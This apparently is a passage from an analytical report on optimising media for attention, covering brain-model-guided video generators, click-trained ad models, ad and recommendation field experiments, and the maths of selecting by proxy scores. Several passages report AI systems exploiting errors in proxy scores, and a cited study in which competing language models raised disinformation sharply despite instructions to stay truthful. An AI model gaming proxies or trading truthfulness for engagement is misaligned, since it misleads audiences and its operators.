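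The search produced roughly what neuroscientists would expect: faces for a region that responds to faces, landscapes and other scenes for one that responds to places, and coherent motion for the motion-sensitive area MT. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues fixed the first frame as an image of two stacked plasticine discs, so the search could vary only what happened next. The discs acquired face-like features and moved in coordination when the target was a region involved in perceiving social interaction, but mostly slid and oscillated when it was MT.

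These experiments tested only the model's predictions. Nobody watched the videos in a scanner, and the researchers didn't measure behaviour. The optimised clips scored near the top of the range for natural videos and for clips that neuroscientists had made to activate the same regions, but the scores came from the encoding model that had guided the search. If the model's predictions are too high for some unusual kind of image, a search through hundreds of candidates is likely to find images of that kind. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the videos may reflect the model's biases as well as the brain's preferences, and say that brain imaging in people is still needed.

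NEvo targets visual regions, and activating them is not the same as holding attention. A clip that activates MT as strongly as possible may just be full of movement. The loop would work with any score, so a producer could replace the target region with a measure of engagement. But in the replay test, no measure of TRIBE v2's predicted activity tracked which moments viewers return to.

### Making videos more memorable

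Dang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Remembering*, went further by testing videos from such a loop on people. Their system, MemCrafter, tries to make generated videos easier to remember. It runs TRIBE v2 on a five-second clip and averages the predicted activity within each of 200 cortical regions. It then calculates a memorability score:

m = b + Σ wⱼrⱼ,

where rⱼ is the activity in region j compared with its average in the training clips, and the weights wⱼ and constant b come from fitting human memory data in VideoMem.

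On 297 clips not used in the fitting, the score had a rank correlation of 0.637 with actual memorability. Rodrigues got 0.415 with the same database and brain model. The difference is probably partly because Dang and colleagues sampled clips more evenly across the range of memorability, which raises the correlation without improving the forecast for any one clip.

MemCrafter's prompt changes are more targeted than NEvo's. A language model rewrites the prompt using the score, each brain region's contribution to it, and general knowledge about what those regions do. A second AI system compares eight frames of the clip with the original request to keep the video on subject. After 20 rounds, MemCrafter keeps the clip with the highest combined score for memorability and faithfulness to the request.

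Across 100 test prompts, the process raised the average memorability score to 0.908, from 0.759 when the same generator was used once. The score from a separate memorability predictor, which had not guided the search, rose only from 0.847 to 0.871. The two predictors may use their scales differently, but a much smaller gain on the second would be expected if the search had partly exploited errors in the first.

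Dang and colleagues then showed videos to 30 people in a recognition test. Each person watched a stream of 120 clips and pressed a key on seeing one for the second time. Twenty of the clips were targets, ten from MemCrafter and ten from the commercial generator Seedance-2.5, and each target returned after 45 to 97 other clips. Viewers recognised 85.00 per cent of the MemCrafter videos and 77.14 per cent of the others, a statistically significant difference. (With 300 responses for each system, 77.14 per cent is not a possible result, so the researchers probably excluded some responses.)

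This is evidence about human behaviour, but it doesn't show that predicted brain activity caused the difference. MemCrafter used a different generator, LTX-2.5, and chose from 20 rounds of attempts, while Seedance-2.5 received a single prompt with an added instruction to make the video memorable. Better pictures, repeated attempts or a capable language model could each have produced the same result.

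The researchers ran comparisons that could separate these causes, but they judged the results only by predicted scores. MemCrafter beat a version that made the same number of clips from the original prompt and kept the best, and its score fell when the language model no longer received information about brain regions. The researchers did not compare the brain-based score with one computed directly from visual features, or compare the videos with content optimised using clicks, which needs no brain model. They also did not scan anyone to check whether the videos had the predicted effect on the brain.

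The changes that raised the score are also familiar. Predicted memorability was higher for videos with close-ups and sudden movement, and MemCrafter turned a request for a fox jumping through snow into a close tracking shot of a sudden leap. In the examples Dang and colleagues show, prompts written for one generator also raised the predicted score on the other. A producer might therefore get much of the benefit by copying these techniques without running an encoding model.

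## Field experiments on generated and tailored content

Brain-guided generators optimise a predicted response, but a platform can optimise attention capture directly, because it logs the clicks, viewing time, skips and repeat views of millions of people.

More than 400 million people a day swipe through an endless feed of videos on one of China's largest short-video apps. According to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), the app predicts how long a particular user will watch each candidate video and whether they will like or share it, then combines the predictions into a weighted score.

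Outsiders have to infer such weights from what appears in the feed. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) compared the feeds of accounts with different behaviour. Watching videos changed an account's feed most, followed by following other accounts. Watching only part of a video had little effect, whereas earlier audits had found that watching 75 per cent of a video had as much effect as watching all of it. TikTok's software may have changed between the audits, so findings like these can go out of date quickly.

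Platforms also have enough data to detect small differences. Suppose two versions of an advertisement have click rates of 3.1 and 3.3 per cent. An advertiser would need to show each version about 120,000 times to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. No scanner could process that many people, but the Chinese app serves billions of video recommendations a day.

A video that nobody has watched yet has no viewing logs. A platform can still estimate how it will perform without brain data, either by showing it to a small sample of users first or by using a model trained on the records of older videos.

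### Generators trained or steered by clicks

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that Meta trained directly on click rates to suggest new wordings for an advertiser's text. The training had three steps.

1. **Collect pairs.** Advertisers on Facebook often test several texts with the same image, title and target audience. The researchers paired such texts and marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred.
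2. **Train a reward model.** This second model gives each text a score, r, so that the preferred text in a pair tends to score higher. In the standard formula, the probability that text A beats text B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance of winning. A model that predicted click rates directly was worse at ranking similar texts.
3. **Train the generator.** AdLlama writes texts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely.

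The third step maximises

reward − β × (departure from the original model) − α × (length of the text),

where α and β set the size of the two penalties. The first penalty keeps AdLlama close to the language model it started from, which makes it harder to exploit errors in the reward model. The researchers added the second because AdLlama tended to write texts that were too long.

Like a predicted brain response, the reward model's score is a proxy, but the model was fitted to clicks, a behaviour that advertisers want to change. Clicks are used in place of purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. The model scores a text without any information about who will read it, so AdLlama learns what works for an advertisement's audience as a whole.

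Jiang and colleagues tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. They randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or an earlier model trained to imitate good advertisements. Click rates were 6.7 per cent higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3 per cent compared with 3.1 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the relative increase runs from under 1 to about 13 per cent.

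The experiment compared two AI models, so it doesn't show that AdLlama writes better than people. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more variations of their texts. Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so the extra variations may account for part of the gain. All the researchers worked at Meta at the time.

The same approach works with pictures. *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025) describes how developers used a reward model of users' click preferences to train an image generator for product backgrounds.

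Researchers can also use clicks to choose among a generator's outputs without changing the generator itself. In *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, Daviet and Nishimura combined an image generator with two predictive models, one for click rates and one for whether an image suited the brand. They used active learning, in which the results of each test help determine which images to test next.

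The system ran in a live Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a statement from the journal's publisher, gives average click rates of 0.98 per cent for the system's images, 0.65 per cent for a professional designer's and 0.78 per cent for AI images chosen only for their looks. The system therefore got about 51 per cent more clicks than the designer and 26 per cent more than the other AI images. The second comparison is more informative about the effect of using click data, because AI made both sets of images.

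Eighteen months later, images from the system, which had not been retrained, got 3.38 per cent and the company's new human-made campaign got 3.24 per cent, so the advantage had shrunk to about 4 per cent. The later test ran in a busy booking season and against different human work, so the decline has several possible explanations. The first result isn't a general estimate of how much better AI is than a designer. It came from one company and one designer, who might also have done better with the same click data.

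### AI-made and human-made advertisements

Broader comparisons find smaller differences or none. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed advertisements that the company Taboola placed on news sites. In the raw data, AI-generated images had a click rate of 0.76 per cent and human-made images 0.65 per cent, an apparent advantage of 17 per cent.

But advertisers chose when to use AI, and the ones who did may have had more attractive products. So the researchers compared AI-generated and human-made images only when the same advertiser had launched both on the same day in the same campaign. This left 4,633 advertisements in 1,186 matched sets. Within these sets, AI images got about 7 per cent fewer clicks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 19 per cent fewer to 6 per cent more. The apparent advantage of AI images had come from differences between campaigns.

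Human raters thought that more than 45 per cent of the AI images were definitely or probably made by people. These images got significantly more clicks than the human-made ones, while images that looked like AI did not. Exner and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people dislike images they suspect of being AI-generated. Since nobody randomised how artificial an image looked, the convincing images may have got more clicks because they were better pictures.

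The images date from 2023 and came from Stable Diffusion 2, which is far behind current generators. Newer images should be harder to recognise as AI-made, which would favour AI if the researchers' interpretation is right. PPC Land's *AI ads perform as well as humans if they don't look AI-made* describes a later release of the research, which covered more than 500 million views and again found that AI and human advertisements performed about equally well.

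Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri and colleagues from New York University and Emory University compared advertisements made by human experts, expert-made advertisements modified by AI, and advertisements made entirely by AI, according to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*. *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a summary by the marketing company Dataiads, reports that in a test on Google's display network the fully AI-made advertisements did 19 per cent better than the human ones, while the modified ones were not significantly better.

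The test involved 105,999 views. At Taboola's average click rate of 0.71 per cent, these would have produced only about 750 clicks across all versions, so the 19 per cent could be far from the true figure.

The researchers also found that disclosing the use of AI lowered the click rate by about 31.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. If this drop and the 19 per cent gain from using AI both applied in full to the same advertisement, a labelled AI version would get about 18 per cent fewer clicks than an unlabelled human one (1.19 × 0.685 = 0.815). The effect of labels matters commercially because the European Union's AI Act requires them on AI content.

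In a field experiment reported in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Ju and Aral ran advertisements on the social network X, some made by pairs of people and others by people working with an AI agent. Across 4.9 million views and 7,546 clicks, they found no overall difference between the two groups in click rate, cost per click or viewing time. Advertisements with better text got more clicks, whichever kind of team had made them.

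These results suggest that AI can match ordinary commercial work at lower cost, and that using click data to choose content or train models can improve results further. They provide little evidence about whether content can hold nearly everyone's attention. In the first Instagram test, fewer than one in a hundred viewers clicked on even the most successful images.

### Feeds of AI-made video

Unlike advertisements, which interrupt people who came for something else, a feed of AI-made videos has to attract its own audience. Two large companies each launched such a feed in autumn 2025. Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, asked whether TikTok's model can work when nearly everyone involved is a bot. Dorn's article is a critic's impression, but answering the question would require figures on how long people watch and how often they return, compared with those for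 human-made videos.

OpenAI launched an equivalent app for making and watching videos alongside its Sora 2 model in September 2025, but an update to the company's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) states that the app has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, attributes the shutdown to the computing power Sora consumed. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company intended to bring Sora back.

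The closure is weak evidence about whether AI-made videos hold attention, because an app can be popular and still cost too much to run. It does show a practical disadvantage of generated feeds. OpenAI paid for the computing, whereas TikTok's users supply videos at their own expense. Constantin also recounts that TikTok's existing feed held the attention of Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who became "addicted" to it while researching it for Sora and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday.

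### Tailored messages

A text generator can write a separate version for every reader almost as cheaply as one version for all. Most experiments on tailored content measure persuasion, such as changes in opinion or donations, rather than whether people keep reading or watching.

The results are mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites research in which messages matched to people's personalities or values did better than generic ones, and in which the language model GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. But it also cites large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) also describes conflicting earlier findings. Matz and colleagues found that people considered tailored messages more persuasive, while Hackenburg and Margetts found no effect.

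The donation experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* also had mixed results. Appeals tailored to the reader raised more money than generic appeals in the second study but not in the first. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Tailoring is therefore riskier than sending everyone the same message. If a correct guess about the reader gains as much as a wrong guess loses, tailoring raises more than a generic appeal only when more than half of the guesses are right.

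The choice of message can also matter more than who wrote it. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants chose among four advertisements aimed at two personality traits, openness and neuroticism. For each trait, a person wrote one advertisement and AI wrote the other. The AI advertisements together got 51.1 per cent of the choices and the human ones 48.9 per cent. The most and least chosen advertisements, with 31.8 and 17.0 per cent, were both written by people.

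Researchers have studied tailoring less than the public debate might suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one study in its review had used it. The largest trial covered 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants and 19 language models. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes the trial as drawing attention to how developers train and prompt a model, which can improve a message for every reader at once.

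Persuasion and attention capture are different outcomes, so these results don't transfer directly to viewing time. Even measures closer to persuasion don't always change together. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments in which an AI's conversational style changed how much people trusted it but didn't consistently change what they gave to charity.

### Personal recommendations and popular lists

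Recommendation experiments measure attention more directly. They tailor the choice of item and leave the items themselves unchanged.

In the spring of 2019, Spotify recommended ten podcasts each to 852,937 subscribers who had never played one on the service. One group received recommendations from a neural network that predicted each person's interests from the music they listened to. The other saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) report that the personal recommendations raised the number of podcasts streamed by 28.9 per cent, give or take 3.8.

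Almost all of the increase came from people who would otherwise have played nothing. Tailoring got more people to start listening but didn't make those who would have listened anyway play more. The popular lists were already tailored a little, and a single list for all 17 countries would probably have done worse. Among people who streamed anything, each person's podcasts came from a narrower range of categories, and different people's choices became less alike.

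*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment on an Indian app similar to TikTok. For a month, 2 million users received randomly selected posts instead of a personalised feed, while 6 million kept their usual feed. Random selection cut the time people spent on the app by 35 per cent but the number of posts they viewed by only 14 per cent, which suggests that they also spent less time on each post.

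The 35 per cent reflects both tailoring and popularity, because a random post is poorly matched to the user and, on average, less popular than what a feed normally shows. To separate the two effects, researchers need a third condition in which everyone gets the same popular items.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Netflix in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. They fitted a model of viewing choices to data from 2 million American users and about 7,000 titles, then used it to estimate how often people would watch under other recommendation systems. The table shows the chance of playing something on a given day, relative to 100 for Netflix's current system.

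| Recommendations | Chance of playing something (current system = 100) |
|---|---|
| Random titles | 84 |
| The same popular titles for everyone | 88 |
| An older method of personalisation | 96 |
| The current system | 100 |

Showing everyone the same popular titles instead of random ones gains an estimated 4 points, and replacing those with personal recommendations gains another 12, three times as much.

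However, the comparison understates the appeal of shared favourites. People hear about popular shows from friends and can search for them whatever Netflix recommends, so the 84 already includes some of that appeal. The figures are also estimates, not results from a trial in which people received the popular list. In a related test, the model's predictions of what people would watch instead when recommendations changed correlated at 0.86 with the results of a randomised experiment. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it.

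A randomised trial confirms that better matching still increases viewing, but only slightly. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared a frozen version of Netflix's recommendation system with one that received two months of routine improvements in early 2025. Among 8.56 million subscribers, the improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37 per cent and the number of titles people watched for at least 30 minutes (or to the end, if shorter) by 1.3 per cent. Viewing shifted from the most popular 5 per cent of titles towards moderately popular ones.

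To explain the shift, Aridor and colleagues split a title's value to a user into its general popularity, μ, and that user's personal taste for it, θ. Genevsky and colleagues split choices made in the scanner in a similar way. A list shown to everyone can use only μ, while a personalized list can also use θ.

This split also suggests why tailoring might add more on Netflix than in persuasion experiments. Suppose that popularity and taste vary equally, follow independent normal distributions, and are fully known. With 1,000 titles, a typical user would value the most popular one about 3.2 standard deviations of μ more than an average title, and their own best match about 4.6 more, a gain of 1.3. With four versions of a message, the values are 1.0 and 1.5, a gain of 0.4. Rewordings of one argument probably also differ less in appeal than a documentary and a horror film do.

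The largest well-measured gains in attention therefore come from matching existing content to people rather than from finding what people share. The advertising experiments improved a single version for everyone, with results ranging from no detectable gain to about 50%. They measured clicks, so their percentages aren't comparable with Netflix's. None of these trials generated a different video for each viewer.

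Zielnicki and colleagues found that matching most helped titles with a sizeable but specific audience. It was less helpful for very niche titles, which are hard to target, and for the most popular ones, which appeal to so many people that finding the right viewers matters less.

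## Markets for attention: how much optimisation can gain

The field experiments measured how individuals respond to what a platform shows them. In a market, people also respond to one another, and each video competes with everything else they could be doing. A video's success therefore depends on luck and competition as well as its appeal.

### The same songs in eight worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) measured the role of luck with a website called Music Lab. The 14,341 participants, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same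 world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads.

Quality here means a song's appeal to this audience when people choose alone, measured by the choices of people who saw no counts. A song's share of downloads differed more between the eight worlds than between random halves of the group that chose alone, so quality was not the only influence on success. The best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely became hits, but songs in between could have almost any level of success. Success was also more unequal in each world than in the group without counts.

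Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, first with the songs scattered over a grid and then with them listed in order of downloads. The ordered list made success more unequal and less predictable. The best songs had the least predictable market shares. A producer with an excellent song could expect it to do at least fairly well, but could not know whether it would do enormously well.

The market was small and artificial, and people could visit only once and couldn't discuss the songs. Salganik and colleagues suspect that social influence is much stronger in real markets, where marketing and the media add to it. A follow-up with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray*, used download counts that inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

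Better songs still did better on average. A company that releases hundreds of items can therefore let good and bad luck cancel out, but someone who wants one particular video to reach nearly everybody can't average out luck this way.

### How far a post will spread

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used 852 million tweets containing links to try to predict how often people would retweet a post before anyone had reacted to it. Their best model explained 48 per cent of the variance, nearly all of it from how often people had retweeted the author's earlier posts. Features of the content, such as the topic and the website linked to, explained less than 5 per cent. These features were coarse, so a modern model that reads the linked article would probably do better.

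To estimate how much of the rest was luck, Martin and colleagues simulated 8 billion cascades (chains of retweets) in a network of 7 million accounts. When all posts were equally catchy, someone who knew exactly how catchy they were and who had posted them could explain 93 per cent of the variance in cascade size. When catchiness varied by just 15 per cent between posts, someone with the same knowledge could explain at most 60 per cent, because catchier posts occasionally set off very large cascades whose size is mostly chance. The simulated network is much simpler than Twitter. The variance explained also depends heavily on a few huge cascades, so ranking posts may be easier than predicting their exact reach.

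Forecasts improve once people start to react. Cheng (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, found that separate cascades of the same photo on Facebook differed greatly in size, but could still predict which would end up largest. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*, forecast how many people would join a discussion. Compared with a forecast from the opening post alone, their model's squared error was 44 per cent lower after 20 minutes on Bluesky and 76 per cent lower after three hours on a Reddit forum about the future. Part of this gain is automatic, because the early participants count towards the final number.

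Martin and colleagues object that such a forecast only predicts that a post will succeed tomorrow because it is succeeding today, which doesn't help anyone make a successful post. The forecast does help a platform that first tries out new items on a few users.

Content seems to matter more in some places than others. *Modeling Engagement with Brand and Organizational TikTok Videos Using Machine-Assisted Theory-Ensemble Annotation* (Paekivi and Karjus, 2026) used an AI model to label 9,654 videos from 30 Estonian accounts for 75 features, such as mood, camera framing and the type of opening hook. The study's statistical model explained 27 per cent of the variance in likes for accounts not used to fit it. The content features added only 6 to 8 percentage points to what follower numbers and the video's age explained.

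For sponsored Instagram posts, *Predicting Engagement with Sponsored Content Across Account Types on Instagram* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 32 per cent, for likes predicted from content alone. But a post's content can also reveal who posted it, for example by showing a famous face, so some of the 32 per cent may be due to the account. Likes were hardest to predict from content for the biggest celebrities' posts.

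### What current models can predict

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested current models on headlines from Upworthy, a news site that had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article. Claude Opus 5.5 picked the headline with more clicks in 72.1 per cent of 2,892 pairs. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, did so in 53.7 per cent. After training on click records from earlier experiments, the smaller model reached 86.5 per cent, outperforming the far more capable Opus 5.5, which had not received that training.

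The pairs were easy to judge because Jung and An took the most clearly separated pair from each experiment. When a version of the small model had to pick the best of all an article's headlines (four on average), it was right 47 per cent of the time.

The benefit of training also depended on which behaviour was being predicted. For likes on 200 new short videos, the trained model was right 78 per cent of the time and an untrained Claude model 58 per cent, with both given text describing the frames. For watch time, which is closer to holding attention, the trained model was right only about 56 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. A model that processes the video itself, rather than text, might do better.

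Other tests give mixed results on how much a model can predict without special training. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) gave screenshots from 330 real web page experiments to Gemini 3 Flash, whose agreement with the actual winners was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Large Language Models Are Natural Video Popularity Predictors*, Kayal, Mettes and colleagues report 82 per cent accuracy for a language model that sorted videos by popularity. But all 13,639 videos were already popular, so the test doesn't show whether the model can pick hits out of ordinary uploads.

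### The gain from choosing the best of many

A generator can easily produce a thousand candidates, so even a poor proxy might be enough to find a very good one. A short calculation can estimate how good. Suppose an item's appeal to a person has a shared part and an individual part, as in the formula from the crowdfunding research, and the shared part makes up a fraction h of the variance. A producer scores N candidates with a proxy whose correlation with shared appeal is r, and picks the one with the highest score.

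1. The highest of the N scores is on average m(N) standard deviations above the mean, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.
2. The winner's shared appeal is above average by only r × m(N), because part of its high score is luck.
3. Shared appeal has a standard deviation of √h when a person's total appeal has one of 1. The proxy contains no information about individual taste, which therefore averages out to zero.

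The gain in a typical person's appeal is then

r × √h × m(N).

For 1,000 candidates, m is about 3.24. The table assumes that half of appeal is shared, which is roughly right for ratings of faces but probably too high for films. The last column gives the proportion of people who would find the winner more appealing than an average candidate.

| How the item is chosen from 1,000 | Gain in standard deviations | People who prefer it to an average candidate |
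|---|---|---|
| Perfect common proxy (r = 1) | 2.3 | 99.9% |
| Proxy with r = 0.3 | 0.7 | 76% |
| Proxy with r = 0.05 | 0.1 | 55% |
| Perfect tailoring, one choice per person | 3.2 | Almost 100% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume normal distributions, independent candidates from one pool, a proxy that is equally informative at every score, and viewers who ignore one another's choices. The last assumption did not hold for visitors to Music Lab. The value of 0.05 is close to the average correlation between predicted cortical activity and YouTube replays, although that test compared moments within a video rather than whole videos.

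If such a perfect proxy existed, an item selected with it could please nearly everybody more than an average item would. But people would choose between that item and a personalised feed, whose best match for each person is almost a standard deviation better.

Improving the proxy increases the gain far more than adding candidates does. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises m only from 3.24 to 4.86. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit for m of √(2 ln N). By that limit, a producer whose proxy has an r of 0.05 would need more than 10⁸² candidates, which is more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe, to match what a producer with an r of 0.3 gains from 1,000.

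The winner's score is also a poor guide to the gain. With an r of 0.3, the winning score is 3.24 standard deviations above average, but the item's shared appeal is only 0.97 above. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this kind of bias in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored better. When the models used 16 test questions to choose between versions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on other questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. A producer therefore needs to test the winner on new viewers to estimate the gain.

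### Where the formula is too optimistic

The formula treats the proxy as equally reliable for ordinary and extreme items, but selecting the top scorer from a thousand candidates picks extreme ones. Suppose a proxy rewards rapid cuts because, among ordinary videos, people tend to watch those with faster cuts for longer. The highest score may then go to a video with ten cuts a second, which viewers would find unbearable.

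*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) includes a small constructed example of selecting outputs by a proxy score. The average true value of an output is 0.31. Selecting the output with the highest proxy score from a moderate number raises the average to about 0.68, but selecting from thousands lowers it towards 0.10, because the proxy gives its highest score to a rare, bad output. With a different proxy, whose largest error is on a common output, selection lowers the true value from the start.

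How soon this happens depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. If such errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the highest scores come mostly from error. *Whether or Where?* (2026) cites an analysis by Kwa and colleagues in which optimising such a proxy fails catastrophically.

Even an ordinary error can mislead a producer. In the Upworthy experiments, headlines with a question mark got fewer clicks than their rivals, but Jung and An found that the small untrained model rated them higher. A generator that followed those ratings would have written many headlines as questions. Opus 5.5 predicted a drop in clicks, but too small a one. So did an older model in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which predicted about 39 per cent of the true drop.

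### Where the formula is too pessimistic

The formula assumes that the producer chooses once from a fixed pool. A generator can start each new round from the last winner, as animal breeders do. With an r of 0.3, one round of 100 candidates gains about 0.5 standard deviations, so ten rounds could gain about 5. A single choice from 1,000 candidates gains about 0.7. The generator might also produce kinds of video that no one has made yet.

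This works only if each round brings as much useful variety as the first and the proxy stays as accurate, and the evidence for that is discouraging. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a simple instruction for a language model often helped, but only 4 to 39 per cent of later rewrites improved on the version they replaced. Videos are different, but they probably also have easy improvements that run out.

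Feedback from viewers is a more convincing reason to expect larger gains, because it improves the proxy. Suppose shared appeal accounts for just 2 per cent of the variation in how long different people watch different videos on one occasion. The average watch time of 100 viewers would still have a correlation of 0.82 with shared appeal (√(0.02/(0.02 + 0.98/100))). Testing 1,000 candidates this way would take 100,000 views, which a large platform can easily supply, and the formula gives a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations. A producer with access to such a test would have little use for a brain model whose correlation is 0.05 or even 0.3.

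Training a proxy on feedback brings slower returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived and tested a rule for language models trained on comparisons between pairs of answers. The gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the optimised model may depart from the original. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the limit by only about 41 per cent. If K grows faster than log M, the model risks exploiting errors in the proxy. In the experiments, a larger AI model stood in for the people whose preferences mattered, so the test confirms the rule for a fairly tidy kind of taste.

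### Rivals, limited hours and changing taste

Rivals can use the same methods, which can reduce each producer's gain while still increasing the total time that people spend watching. In a simple model, people divide their free time among options in proportion to e^appeal. A hundred equally appealing videos together take half of that time, so each gets 0.5 per cent. If one producer raises a video's appeal by 0.7, its share doubles to 1.0 per cent. If all hundred producers do the same, each video gets only 0.67 per cent, so two thirds of the individual gain disappears, but the videos together now take 67 per cent of people's free time instead of 50.

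Total viewing time can't grow for long, because people also have to work and sleep. TikTok shows one sign of a limit. In *Exploring the limits of predicting user watching behavior with short-form videos*, Coimbra Vieira, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that people finish at most about 60 per cent of the videos they are shown, and that this share has stayed largely stable over time. In their own experiment and in real-world data, simple information about the video, particularly its length, best predicted whether someone would finish it. Adding the viewer's demographics improved the prediction only marginally. The share of videos that people finish is an imperfect measure of saturation, though, since it could stay the same while people watch for longer each day.

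Competition may also change what producers make. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated audiences. On a social media task, engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per cent, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. Simulated audiences can mispredict what real people click on, so the engagement gain may not carry over to real users. The rise in disinformation is still worrying, because producers who gain little from competing might accept it for even a small advantage.

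People also get used to repeated techniques. Brain responses are less similar across viewers when they rewatch a clip, and the AI-made Instagram images had lost most of their click advantage eighteen months later, though perhaps for other reasons. Neither result shows how quickly an audience tires of a technique used in many different videos, such as a cliffhanger in the first second. Generators make copying easy, so a successful technique may lose its effect sooner than it used to.

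Taste changes for other reasons too. *To Engage Video Viewers, Make More Personal Recommendations*, from the McCombs School of Business, attributes quick changes in what viewers want to news, memes and holidays. *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (2026) reports that Reddit posts were more likely to go viral if they matched a current surge of interest on Wikipedia. But information about these surges barely improved the predictions of the paper's model, raising one accuracy score by 0.003, to 0.358. Platforms change as well. The growth curves that *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026) fitted to posts on X apply only to a three-month period, because any revision of X's algorithm may alter them.

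Some preferences change more slowly. Jung and An trained their model on headlines from before October 2014 and tested it on headlines from the following months, and it still did very well. The features that made Upworthy's readers click were apparently stable for at least half a year. A proxy for general features of good headlines may stay useful for much longer than one for topics.

### Small gains and a billion viewers

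A gain that is tiny for each person can be large in total. Two months of routine improvements to Netflix's recommendations raised viewing by 0.37 per cent. If a billion people each watched an hour of video a day, the same increase would add 13 seconds a day per person, or 3.7 million hours a day in total. If the same increase came every two months for five years, viewing would rise by about 12 per cent.

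A small rise in average viewing can also produce a much larger percentage rise in the number of heavy users. Suppose daily viewing is normally distributed with a mean of 60 minutes and a standard deviation of 30. In a population of a billion, about 1.35 million people watch for more than two and a half hours. If everyone watches three minutes more, that number rises to 1.87 million, an increase of 38 per cent from a 5 per cent rise in the average. Someone concerned about compulsive use, or about a message that reaches a whole electorate, has good reason to care about effects too small for any individual to notice.

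The arithmetic is sound, but it multiplies any errors in its inputs. A correlation of 0.05 from a few dozen videos may in truth be zero or negative, which would mean no gain at any scale. The extra hours may come from a rival app, leaving people's total viewing unchanged. The five-year figure assumes that improvements neither wear off nor get harder to find. The effect on heavy users also depends on the size of the gain. With 13 extra seconds instead of three minutes, only about 33,000 more people would pass the two-and-a-half-hour mark.

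Small gains can therefore matter a great deal to a company or a regulator without bringing anyone close to holding a whole population's attention. Thirteen seconds a day is worth a lot of money, but it is too little to count as capturing someone's attention. Netflix's improvement also came from better personal matching, so it is weak evidence of what a common proxy could add.
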